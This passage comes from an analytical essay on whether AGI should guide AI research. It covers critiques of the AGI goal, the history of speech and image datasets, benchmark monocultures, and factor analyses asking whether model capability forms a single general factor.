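Psychometricians, the psychologists who measure mental abilities, answer that misusing a measure does not refute it. Cave agrees. He takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and he thinks proposing to drop the word would be "quixotic". Brigham's retraction helps the psychometricians' case, because his false claim about test scores failed on scientific grounds.

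Defenders of IQ tests also have positive evidence. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) criticises the tests but lists research in which IQ scores predict people's health, length of life, education and occupation. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that a test is valid if it helps predict how well someone will do in a wider and more important area of life. Other psychometricians try to avoid value judgements altogether. They propose studying only the general factor, a statistical quantity, because cultures disagree about what "intelligence" means.

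This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the history that the tests measure nothing. It doesn't affect Cave's claim, which is about the word and how people use it. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also point out that a prediction about health or work matters only because people value health and work, so choosing what to predict still involves values.

Some of the predictions may also be partly self-fulfilling. Britain once used intelligence tests to send some children to longer, more academic schooling and others to a shorter course. Suppose one child scores just above the cut-off and another just below it. The first gets years of extra teaching and later a better job. The score predicted the job, but the schooling may have caused the difference. Researchers can check for this by comparing children who scored differently but had the same schooling. If their scores still predict their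 jobs, the sorting cannot be the whole explanation.

Scientists can still study a thick concept. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which is full of value judgements. Doctors still measure blood pressure, and they do not usually mistake it for health itself.

### Which tasks count, and for whom

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li think the makers of machine learning benchmarks face the same choices as the makers of IQ tests. Both pick a few tasks from an enormous number of possible ones, score the answers and often combine the scores into one number.

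One IQ test has up to 15 kinds of task, including vocabulary, visual puzzles and repeating a list of digits. SuperGLUE, a popular language benchmark, averaged results from eight tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding technologies for English". In each case, somebody had to decide which tasks to include and whose abilities or needs they would represent. A child who speaks another language at home may do badly on a vocabulary test but reason well. A model can lead the SuperGLUE table and still be of little use to someone who writes in Swahili.

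Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer the approach of HELM, a later benchmark for language models. Its makers chose tasks from real uses, reported several measures separately and listed what they had left out. One task is to detect abusive text. People in different places disagree about what is abusive, so the makers of such a test must decide whose judgement counts as correct. If they left the task out to avoid that decision, a model could score well despite handling abuse badly.

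The consequences are also similar. A school system that gives fewer resources to low scorers makes it harder for them to catch up. When a new kind of model does badly on a popular benchmark, investors and researchers tend to neglect it, so it may fall further behind the established kind.

The comparison has limits. A wrong ranking can be unjust to a child, but there is no reason to think it is unjust to a language model. A bad benchmark harms the people for whom the resulting product works badly. Choices based on values also need not make the results arbitrary. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that once the makers of a benchmark have settled its purpose and tasks, only evidence should decide which model does better.

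### Six traps

Two years later, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li turned from the tests to the goal itself, with 14 co-authors from universities, research institutes and companies including Google. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), they describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

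Critics warn of an "illusion of consensus," because people who share a word can easily believe that they share a goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance across most economically valuable work, but in December 2024 journalists reported that the company's agreement with Microsoft instead required systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very profitable product that did only one job could meet the profit requirement without meeting the charter's definition.

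The definitions vary even more outside OpenAI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects many of them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed asking whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

A vague goal also encourages bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards it. Suppose a team tries 20 useless changes to a model, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one will look good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the team then reports the lucky change as the idea it set out to test, readers will mistake a result found by searching for a confirmed prediction. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this confusion is common in machine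 learning, and that nobody can refute a claim about AGI without knowing what the claim is. They also criticise researchers who described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", which made the result sound like a human ability.

Their third trap, presuming value-neutrality, means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. They cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures how well an agent achieves its goals. By that definition, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which succeeds in every environment, is extremely intelligent. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes an alternative in which intelligence includes judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. The choice of definition could affect what companies build, since a machine that judges its goals might object to its instructions. Legg and Hutter's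 definition has the advantage of letting people ask separately how capable a system is and whether its goals are good. That is a reason to choose it, but it depends on what people want from a definition.

Research goals can also become popular through luck or money, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a goal lottery. Neural networks revived in the 2010s partly through such luck, because chips that could do many calculations at once happened to suit them. The paper's main example is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks. High scores bring prestige and funding, but they are often poor predictors of how well a model will work in real use, partly because test questions leak into training data. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cautiously extend this criticism to the ARC puzzles.

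The term "generality debt" is modeled on "technical debt," the programmers' term for shortcuts in code that cause extra work later. Developers build up generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A civil engineer can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can test a chatbot this way until someone decides how it will be used, such as whether nurses will check drug doses with it.

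The last trap is what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call normalised exclusion, in which developers routinely leave people out of setting goals. They argue that this also makes products worse. In 2015 the press reported that image software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and more than eight years later companies had still not solved the problem. The group adds that AGI researchers often ignore psychologists' long disputes about intelligence. Computing costs exclude others, since even leading universities have only a fraction of the large companies' computing power.

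### Many goals, chosen by more people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals. They suggest dividing computing power more evenly among approaches, and letting users, experts from other fields, people the systems affect and the workers who label data have a say in the goals. Halving the number of fractures that doctors miss on X-rays, without raising more false alarms, would be one such goal. Engineers would know what to build, and a hospital could check whether they had succeeded.

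A specific goal can still be a poor one. Getting the top score on SuperGLUE is specific, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard chasing such scores as a trap. The X-ray goal is better because patients and doctors have a reason to want it. Much of the benefit would therefore depend on who chooses the goals.

They also answer the view that AGI should remain the goal and only needs a better definition. Their example is the Google DeepMind scheme by Morris and colleagues, which sorts systems into levels of AGI. They concede that this scheme partly avoids the first and third traps and that other definitions might do better, but they still reject the goal for three reasons.

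One argument against making AGI the single goal is that people usually want it as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many goals. This argument will persuade only those who already prefer many goals. A distant goal also leaves room for different approaches, as the rival definitions from Chollet, Hendrycks and Goldfeder show. But researchers need little money to choose a definition, while the largest models cost so much that a few companies decide which approach gets most of the computing power.

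Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that careful definitions cannot remove the hype around "AGI". A later event supports their view. When OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era", the announcement used neither the levels nor the percentage scores, though both were available. That is a good reason for researchers to avoid the term in public claims, but a weaker reason to abandon the aim, because a company could pursue the same systems under another name and attract the same hype.

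Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' remaining reason is that people who pursue AGI often lose sight of human needs. If the field must have one overarching goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI. They would use democratic procedures to settle what counts as a benefit, which would make the goal more specific, but they do not design the procedures. OpenAI already has both goals, since its charter defines AGI and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that a single goal may sometimes be right, and mention the climate crisis as a possible case.

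The traps might come from any vague and prestigious goal rather than from AGI in particular. Several of the paper's examples have little to do with AGI. The image software failed on Black people's faces in 2015, when few companies were advertising AGI, and researchers chase scores on ordinary benchmarks too. The paper also notes that people disagree about what privacy and fairness mean. It claims only that AGI makes such problems worse. Showing that would require comparing areas of AI where researchers talk about AGI with areas where they do not, and the paper has no such comparison.

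AGI probably adds something to two of the traps. Generality debt depends on the promise that one system will do everything, and exclusion gets worse when only a few companies can afford to compete. The other four could affect any field with a vague goal and a lot of money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore make a strong case that anyone who invokes AGI should say which definition they mean and what the system is for. Their case for giving up the goal is weaker, partly because they do not weigh what pursuing it has achieved. One general model produced the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026. The critics could fairly reply that people were able to judge those results because each problem was specific.

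### What researchers said they wanted

The best-known evidence on what researchers think of the goal comes from the AAAI report, which Francesca Rossi of IBM and 24 other researchers published in March 2025. AAAI surveyed its community for the report and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

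Asked which should take priority, 77% of respondents chose "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI, according to a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong.

The number of people behind this split is uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered. In a random sample of even 150, a gap of 54 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But people chose whether to answer, and those with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to do so.

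The question's wording is a bigger problem. Few people would choose a system with an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher could want AGI and still put safety first. Other answers suggest that many respondents held both views. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed halting research until safety measures were in place, and 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control. The question also did not cover whether the field should have a single goal, so the 77% cannot be counted as supporting the remedy Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose.

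On a separate question, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* took the survey to mean that the field was pursuing AGI in the wrong way. Someone who objects to the method may still fully support the goal. The respondents' answer was also a forecast, made before the models of 2026 learned to solve unfamiliar games and prove hundreds of new theorems, and the same researchers might well answer differently now. Their order of priorities is a matter of values, so progress alone does not make it out of date, though stronger models could change how they weigh the risks.

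## Did the goal decide which data were collected and which tests were run?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as their single goal, but dropping it would change the research only if the goal has been guiding it. Some people think researchers wanted machines to match people, and so gathered examples of what people can do and tried to raise scores on tests of human abilities. On the rival account, researchers gathered whatever data they could get and chose tasks that a sponsor would pay for, a computer could run and a program could score, and the talk of intelligence came afterwards. Speech, pictures and text are good cases to check because we know something about what people working on each said they were doing at the time.

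### Speech

In 1952 Bell Labs built Audrey, a machine that recognised spoken digits by comparing the pattern of a sound with a stored template for each digit. It used no knowledge of language. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, thought this approach was a dead end. In 1969 he called for a halt to speech recognition research and insisted that a machine would need to know a language about as well as a native speaker, according to the conference abstract *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019).

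The US defence research agency ARPA followed that advice when it funded a speech programme as part of AI in 1971. Its researchers wrote explicit rules for grammar and meaning. The media scholar Xiaochang Li contrasts their work with IBM's in the book *Divination Engines*, which Green (2026) reviewed. IBM started its own speech group at about the same time because smaller, cheaper computers were competing with its mainframes, as Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, and speech recognition promised a new market for powerful machines.

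IBM's statistical method needed no model of a listener. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, but "recognise speech" is 100 times as common in the system's training text. The system multiplies each score by the phrase's relative frequency, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.5 × 100 = 50 for "recognise speech". It therefore picks "recognise speech" without using the meaning of either phrase. Green stresses that IBM adopted such methods before there was enough text to use them properly, and that the methods then increased the demand for text.

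The tests came from a different sponsor, ARPA (by then called DARPA). In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager there, had a small budget and wanted to measure what the agency got for its money. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the contest he proposed. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. One researcher complained that the contest was "like being in first grade again".

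The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. The next year five more teams joined, and the statistical approach won easily.

Counting wrong words is a crude way to score speech recognition. If someone says "do not ship the parts", a machine that leaves out "the" gets the same score as one that leaves out "not", one error in five words, though the second error reverses the instruction. But the count was easy to compute, and researchers used it to settle arguments that had gone on for years. DARPA extended this approach to other language research, where, in Li's words, statistical methods produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively".

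Speech recognition is the strongest case for the view that the goal of intelligence did not decide which data were collected. The people who called their work AI wanted to use rules and knowledge, and they lost to people who wanted to sell computers or account for a defence budget. The task came from a human ability, but that does not explain why IBM collected millions of words of legal documents.

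### Pictures

Human abilities had much more influence on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that made neural networks famous. Schwarz (2025), in the Princeton University article *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, traces it to January 2007, when the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum. Fellbaum had spent 20 years helping to build WordNet, a database of more than 145,000 English words started by George Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology. Li decided to build something similar for pictures.

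Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and four colleagues presented the first version of the ImageNet dataset in their 2009 paper *ImageNet*. That version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, about 600 per category. LabelMe, one of the larger earlier collections, had 37,000 images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). ImageNet later grew to more than 14 million images.

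The team took its categories from WordNet and searched the web for pictures of each one. It then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether the pictures matched the category. Koch and Peterson note that the site let researchers pay less than the minimum wage, which some have since said they regret, and that a university could not otherwise have afforded the work.

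The 2009 paper began with the growing number of images on the internet and the need for better ways to index, retrieve and organise them, and did not give general intelligence as its reason. In talks and later papers the ambition was larger, to "map out the entire world of objects" (quoted in Hanna, 2023). Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, credit much of the field's progress to "north stars", critical problems that can galvanise a whole discipline. Their example is object recognition, which is far narrower than intelligence and close to the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. Fei-Fei Li was explaining the success of her own project 13 years later, so the essay is better evidence of how the project's makers saw it in 2022 than of why they began it.

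*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole, 2021) examines the assumptions behind ImageNet through the texts that surrounded its creation. It identifies a belief that more data is better and a habit of leaving the labellers' work out of sight. Neither follows from a wish to copy human vision, and a child can learn to recognise a giraffe from a picture book without seeing 600 photographs.

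The yearly contest based on ImageNet moved further from how people see. It used 1,000 of the categories, with more than a million images for training and 100,000 for the final test. Each image had one official label, but a photograph often shows several things, so a program got credit if the label was among its five guesses. More than 100 of the categories were breeds of dog, an odd sample of what a person needs to recognise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the creators of datasets often rely on an intuitive sense of what the technical challenges are. Telling two breeds of terrier apart is hard, so this motive probably explains the dog categories better than commerce or a theory of intelligence does.

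### Text from the web

Language models learn mostly from text that nobody wrote for them. In their 2009 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that such data explains why machines had done so well at transcription and translation, which are much harder than sorting documents by topic. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, and leave behind huge numbers of matched examples. A news agency that publishes in two languages, for example, produces training data without meaning to. The three researchers advised others to use data that already exists in bulk rather than hope for labelled data that nobody will produce.

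That is a good argument from convenience. The next step Koch and Peterson describe came in 2013, when a group at Google showed that networks could learn useful relationships just by predicting words. The answers were already in the text, so nobody had to pay for labels, and researchers could use far more data than ImageNet's makers could have had people check.

OpenAI, by contrast, made AGI its aim in its 2018 Charter, two years before it published GPT-3, the large language model that came before ChatGPT. About 60% of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of the web that a non-profit had been building since before OpenAI existed. OpenAI filtered the archive to keep pages that resembled sources it trusted. It also favoured Wikipedia, which made up about 0.6% of the text it collected but 3% of the training mix.

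The goal did not create the material, but it may explain why OpenAI spent so much on learning from it. A company that wanted only a better translator would have had less reason to train one very large model on everything. Filtering the material also took judgement, but about good writing and reliable facts, which a search engine company would also want.

### Tests for general knowledge

The tests that companies now advertise refer to general intelligence much more openly. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 companies and laboratories highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. This makes it hard to compare models, which was the original purpose of common tests.

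The second most popular category was what Baack and colleagues call "general knowledge application". Many of these benchmarks are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning, and their results as progress towards AGI, but most of the questions are about science and engineering, especially mathematics. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing.

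The finding about mathematics is more informative than the conclusion about marketing. If developers chose tests because they wanted to match human abilities, we would expect many more tests of persuading a worried patient or noticing that a colleague is upset. Mathematics problems have answers a program can check. Still, a developer could want general intelligence and use mathematics as the best measure available, much as DARPA counted words. The figures also cover only the tests that companies chose to highlight in public, and companies may run quite different ones in private.

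### What researchers said they valued

If intelligence were guiding everyday research, we might expect researchers to mention it when they explain why their work matters. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from the two leading machine learning conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They marked by hand every sentence that presented some quality as desirable, and found 59 values in more than 3,500 sentences.

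| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Intelligence is not in the top six. Generalisation comes closest, but researchers usually meant that a program also did well on other data or other tasks. Most of the papers (68%) did not mention any need in society, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued using few resources, and many papers used the savings to build something larger.

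Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47%. That fits the view that commercial interests were steering the field, though companies may also have hired people whose papers would have been influential anyway.

These numbers reflect only what authors wrote, and authors leave out what their readers take for granted. An engineer may describe a new alloy without mentioning aircraft, even if the work was funded because of its use in aircraft. Highly cited papers are also a poor sample of ordinary ones. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, but they agreed much better on which values were most common across all the papers, so the ranking is fairly reliable. The papers also predate the public excitement about chatbots, and a sample from 2026 might look different.

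### How the field narrowed

Koch and Peterson asked how the tests affected the field. They interviewed 45 people, including researchers, officials and executives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched for terms connected with five approaches to machine learning and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

The number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, the year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share shrank as the field grew.

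Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, and blame it partly on benchmarks. If a top score is the surest way to get published, a young researcher's safest plan is to slightly improve the method that is already winning. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which showed how accuracy rose with the number of examples, so a reader could see which program learned faster. Tables of final scores have largely replaced them. Chollet's complaint that benchmarks ignore how efficiently a program acquires a skill is partly about this change.

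The interviews support the story about careers, but the publication counts are not enough to show that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked better. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statisticians' rule about locking test data away and the field still made real progress.

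A few institutions also decided what counted as success. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch reported that datasets from about a dozen institutions accounted for at least half of all dataset use. Communications of the ACM reported that only eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times in five years of papers, while most appeared in fewer than ten. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which the people who set the tests also build the systems and benefit when others adopt them.

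Koch and Peterson think the field came closer to its old goal of general AI because it gave up that goal and worked on commercial tasks. Speech recognition fits this account well. But by 2021, when their history stops, OpenAI had already built GPT-3 with AGI as its declared aim.

### Chips made for video games

AlexNet's design closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable weights instead of about 10,000. Training AlexNet was practical because the team used graphics chips, which Nvidia had developed for video games and film effects.

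In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker named this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". An idea wins by suiting the hardware and software that happen to exist, whether or not it is better than its rivals. The support vector machine, a popular method of the 1990s and 2000s, was unlucky. In its usual form it compares training examples with one another, and a million images make about 500 billion pairs. A neural network works through its examples in small batches, so ten times as many images take about ten times as much work per pass. Most of that work is simple arithmetic that a graphics chip can do in parallel.

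Luck with chips can explain why one method won without anyone having a theory of intelligence. It explains the data collection less well, because Fei-Fei Li's group started collecting images before anyone knew that neural networks on graphics chips would make the best use of them. Once that was known, hardware and data reinforced each other, because a method that improves with size gives companies a reason to buy more of both. Large companies also found the approach predictable. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, while nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

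### Did the meaning of "intelligence" shrink?

Some critics think the methods shaped the goal, rather than the reverse. The essay *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that people are redefining intelligence as whatever AI can do, which is mostly pattern recognition and prediction from data. For example, game-playing programs treat play as making legal moves in order to win, while people who meet for a weekly poker game are also there for the company. The essay warns that this narrower idea of intelligence could limit what people aspire to and weaken ideals such as knowledge, creativity and democracy.

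Benchmarks heavy in mathematics fit this worry better than the definitions of AGI do. Hendrycks and colleagues included long-term memory and hearing, where models scored badly, and Goldfeder and colleagues cited a test in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chollet's games reward working out what to do, not just copying past patterns. Researchers' definitions seem to have stayed broad, while the advertised scores cover much less. The essay gives examples but doesn't measure change over time, so a study of how textbooks, job advertisements or newspapers have used the word "intelligence" since the 1950s would help.

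### Evidence that would settle it

The goal seems to have become more influential over time. It had little effect on IBM's and DARPA's speech research. A single human ability, recognising objects, inspired ImageNet. Availability and cost explain most of the choice of text for language models, but the ambition to build general intelligence probably explains part of the scale.

This judgement rests heavily on stated reasons, which people often write for whoever is paying. Koch and Peterson quote Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that apply experts' rules, on how ARPA funded AI in the 1970s. Researchers who knew almost nothing about the military had to explain what their work would do for it. Agency staff found the explanations silly and wrote their own, which the researchers never saw. A historian who trusted the files in Washington would think that military needs had guided the work.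 Talk of AGI in a request to investors could be just as misleading.

Private records from before the data existed would be better evidence. ImageNet's grant applications and OpenAI's early planning documents might show whether anyone rejected cheap, plentiful data because it would not teach a model the ability they wanted. *Bringing the People Back In* (2020) proposes part of this work, a study of how dataset makers explained their decisions and what conditions they worked under.

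Comparing developers who say they are trying to build AGI with those who do not would also help. If both groups train on the same mixture of text and advertise the same kinds of test, the goal is making little difference to the choice of data or tests. The releases that Baack and colleagues collected would be a good place to start.

We need a comparison outside AI to test whether hardware explains the shift to neural networks. Chemists who screen molecules for possible drugs aren't trying to build a mind, and Haigh notes that neural networks won a prominent contest in that field too. If neural networks displaced older methods there as fast as they did in computer vision, better chips and more data would be enough to explain the change.

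## Is machine ability one quantity?

Companies report a new model's scores on dozens of benchmarks, but people comparing models usually want one number. Combining the scores makes sense if they all reflect the same underlying ability. The term "AGI" suggests that they do, because it recalls the general factor that psychologists found in human test results. Researchers have now applied the same method, factor analysis, to machines.

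### Where a general factor comes from

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 when they show no such tendency and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed that a single general ability underlies them.

The size of the general factor follows from the correlations. Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. Psychologists rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1, which makes a total of 4. They then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of that total as possible. The tests are all alike here, so each gets the same weight, and the size of the factor is

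1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8

In the sum 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, the 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and each 0.6 is its correlation with one of the other three tests. Dividing 2.8 by 4 gives 70%, so the first factor, a single number per person, accounts for 70% of the variation in the scores. The other three factors account for 10% each. If the four tests were uncorrelated, each factor would account for 25%, and none would be general.

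In human tests, the largest factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). This is a solid finding about scores, but it doesn't establish what causes the pattern. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that doesn't require a general ability. If the mind has many separate abilities and each test draws on several of them, test scores will correlate because the tests draw on some of the same abilities.

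Suppose four abilities are unrelated, so that a person with a good memory is no more likely than anyone else to be patient. Each test draws equally on three of them.

| Test | Memory | Reading | Arithmetic | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Word problems | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Bookkeeping | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Quick quiz | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so their correlation is 2/3. The largest factor has a size of 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3, or 75% of the variance. That is more than in the first example, although no ability appears in all four tests. We would therefore expect a strong general factor if there is one general ability, but also if there are many abilities and the tests overlap.

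### Factors in benchmark scores

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes that one number describes a model's capability but acknowledges that no single number can describe it fully.

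The assumption works well, since most models' results are close to what the index predicts. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest factor in the same data captures about half the variance, and every benchmark contributes to it positively and by a similar amount. The second factor is barely larger than random numbers would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at computer use and office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which Anthropic had deliberately made good at the first two.

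Studies from 2026 mostly find an even larger general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores from a public leaderboard for 96 model set-ups, each one model at one level of reasoning effort. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses scores from the company that runs that leaderboard. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) and *Messier* (2026) cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

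| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 7% separates reasoning from routine execution |
| Zhu | 96 set-ups | 12 | 79% | No other factor stands out from random noise |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | No other factor stands out from random noise |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 16 set-ups | 54 | 67% | 10% reflects the software around the model |
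| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups | 55% | It takes three factors to reach 80% |

These shares come from slightly different methods, so small gaps between them mean little. The handling of missing results matters more. When *Messier* ranked the models separately on each benchmark, the largest factor's share fell to between 25% and 33.5%. But many models had no result on some benchmarks, and the researchers gave them the average rank, which weakens any common pattern. Epoch AI filled its gaps with the results of similar models, which could strengthen a common pattern.

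The number of factors also depends on the analyst. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but kept three because that many exceeded what random data would give. Zhu lists earlier studies that kept three factors and eight, and attributes the difference as much to the rule for keeping a factor as to the data.

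Krakauer thinks the general factor hides growing specialisation. After subtracting it, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24 over all ten. Most of this is arithmetic, because a model that does better than its own average on some tests must do worse on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation after removing each model's overall level has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic correlates with short programming tasks. Krakauer also reports that the largest factor's share of the variance fell from 92% in the models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% in those released after September 2024, but the later group has only four models.

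### What the models have in common

Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can create a similar correlation between benchmark scores. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so a sample that spans those years will show high correlations even if the benchmarks measure unrelated things. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own figures, which show a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, such as coding and mathematics, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same field.

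Researchers can test how much of the largest factor is due to date by removing the trend over time and repeating the analysis. In Krakauer's data, the factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, which counted only the variation that the benchmarks have in common, it fell by 14.9 points from 74.5%. Zhu had predicted a strong date effect, defined in advance as a drop of at least 15 points, and reported that the prediction failed. Date explains part of the factor, but most of it remains. Zhu adds that the adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because their makers have learned more.

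Other shared causes are harder to remove. Krakauer points out that language models learn from largely the same text, so many models will score higher on every test that touches a topic many websites cover well. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on all of them. Model size matters too. Zhu cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of adjustable weights in a model.

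Performance on different tasks can be correlated because of a common cause that isn't a common ability. Rich countries tend to have good roads, hospitals and schools, so a factor analysis of public services would find a strong general factor. That factor would help predict the quality of one service from another, but it would mostly reflect money, which governments have to spend on each service separately.

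Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and a model is good at all of them because its developer invested in each. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

"More intelligence" is a usable goal in a deep world, but in a contingent one someone still has to decide which abilities to pay for.

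There is evidence both that the general factor is deep and that it is contingent. Language models trained simply to predict web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks, which suggests it is deep. Claude's profile and the money developers spend on training material for particular industries suggest it is contingent. Epoch AI calls the Claude evidence weak, and suggests finding a new benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders can't be sure what is unusual, because they don't know what the models were trained on. ARC-AGI-3 came close to such a test, and models that had done well on the previous version did very badly on it at first.

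### Easy questions that models get wrong

Factor analysis only picks up differences between models. If every model is equally bad at something, their scores on it don't vary, so the weakness doesn't affect the general factor. For example, comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 this way would not reveal that neither could store long-term memories.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for weaknesses of this kind. The Google researchers wrote questions that people find easy but that at least one leading model had got wrong, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The final test has 136 questions, each in four closely related versions, and the researchers put all 544 versions to 18 models six times.

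The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when success required getting all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One try | 16 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

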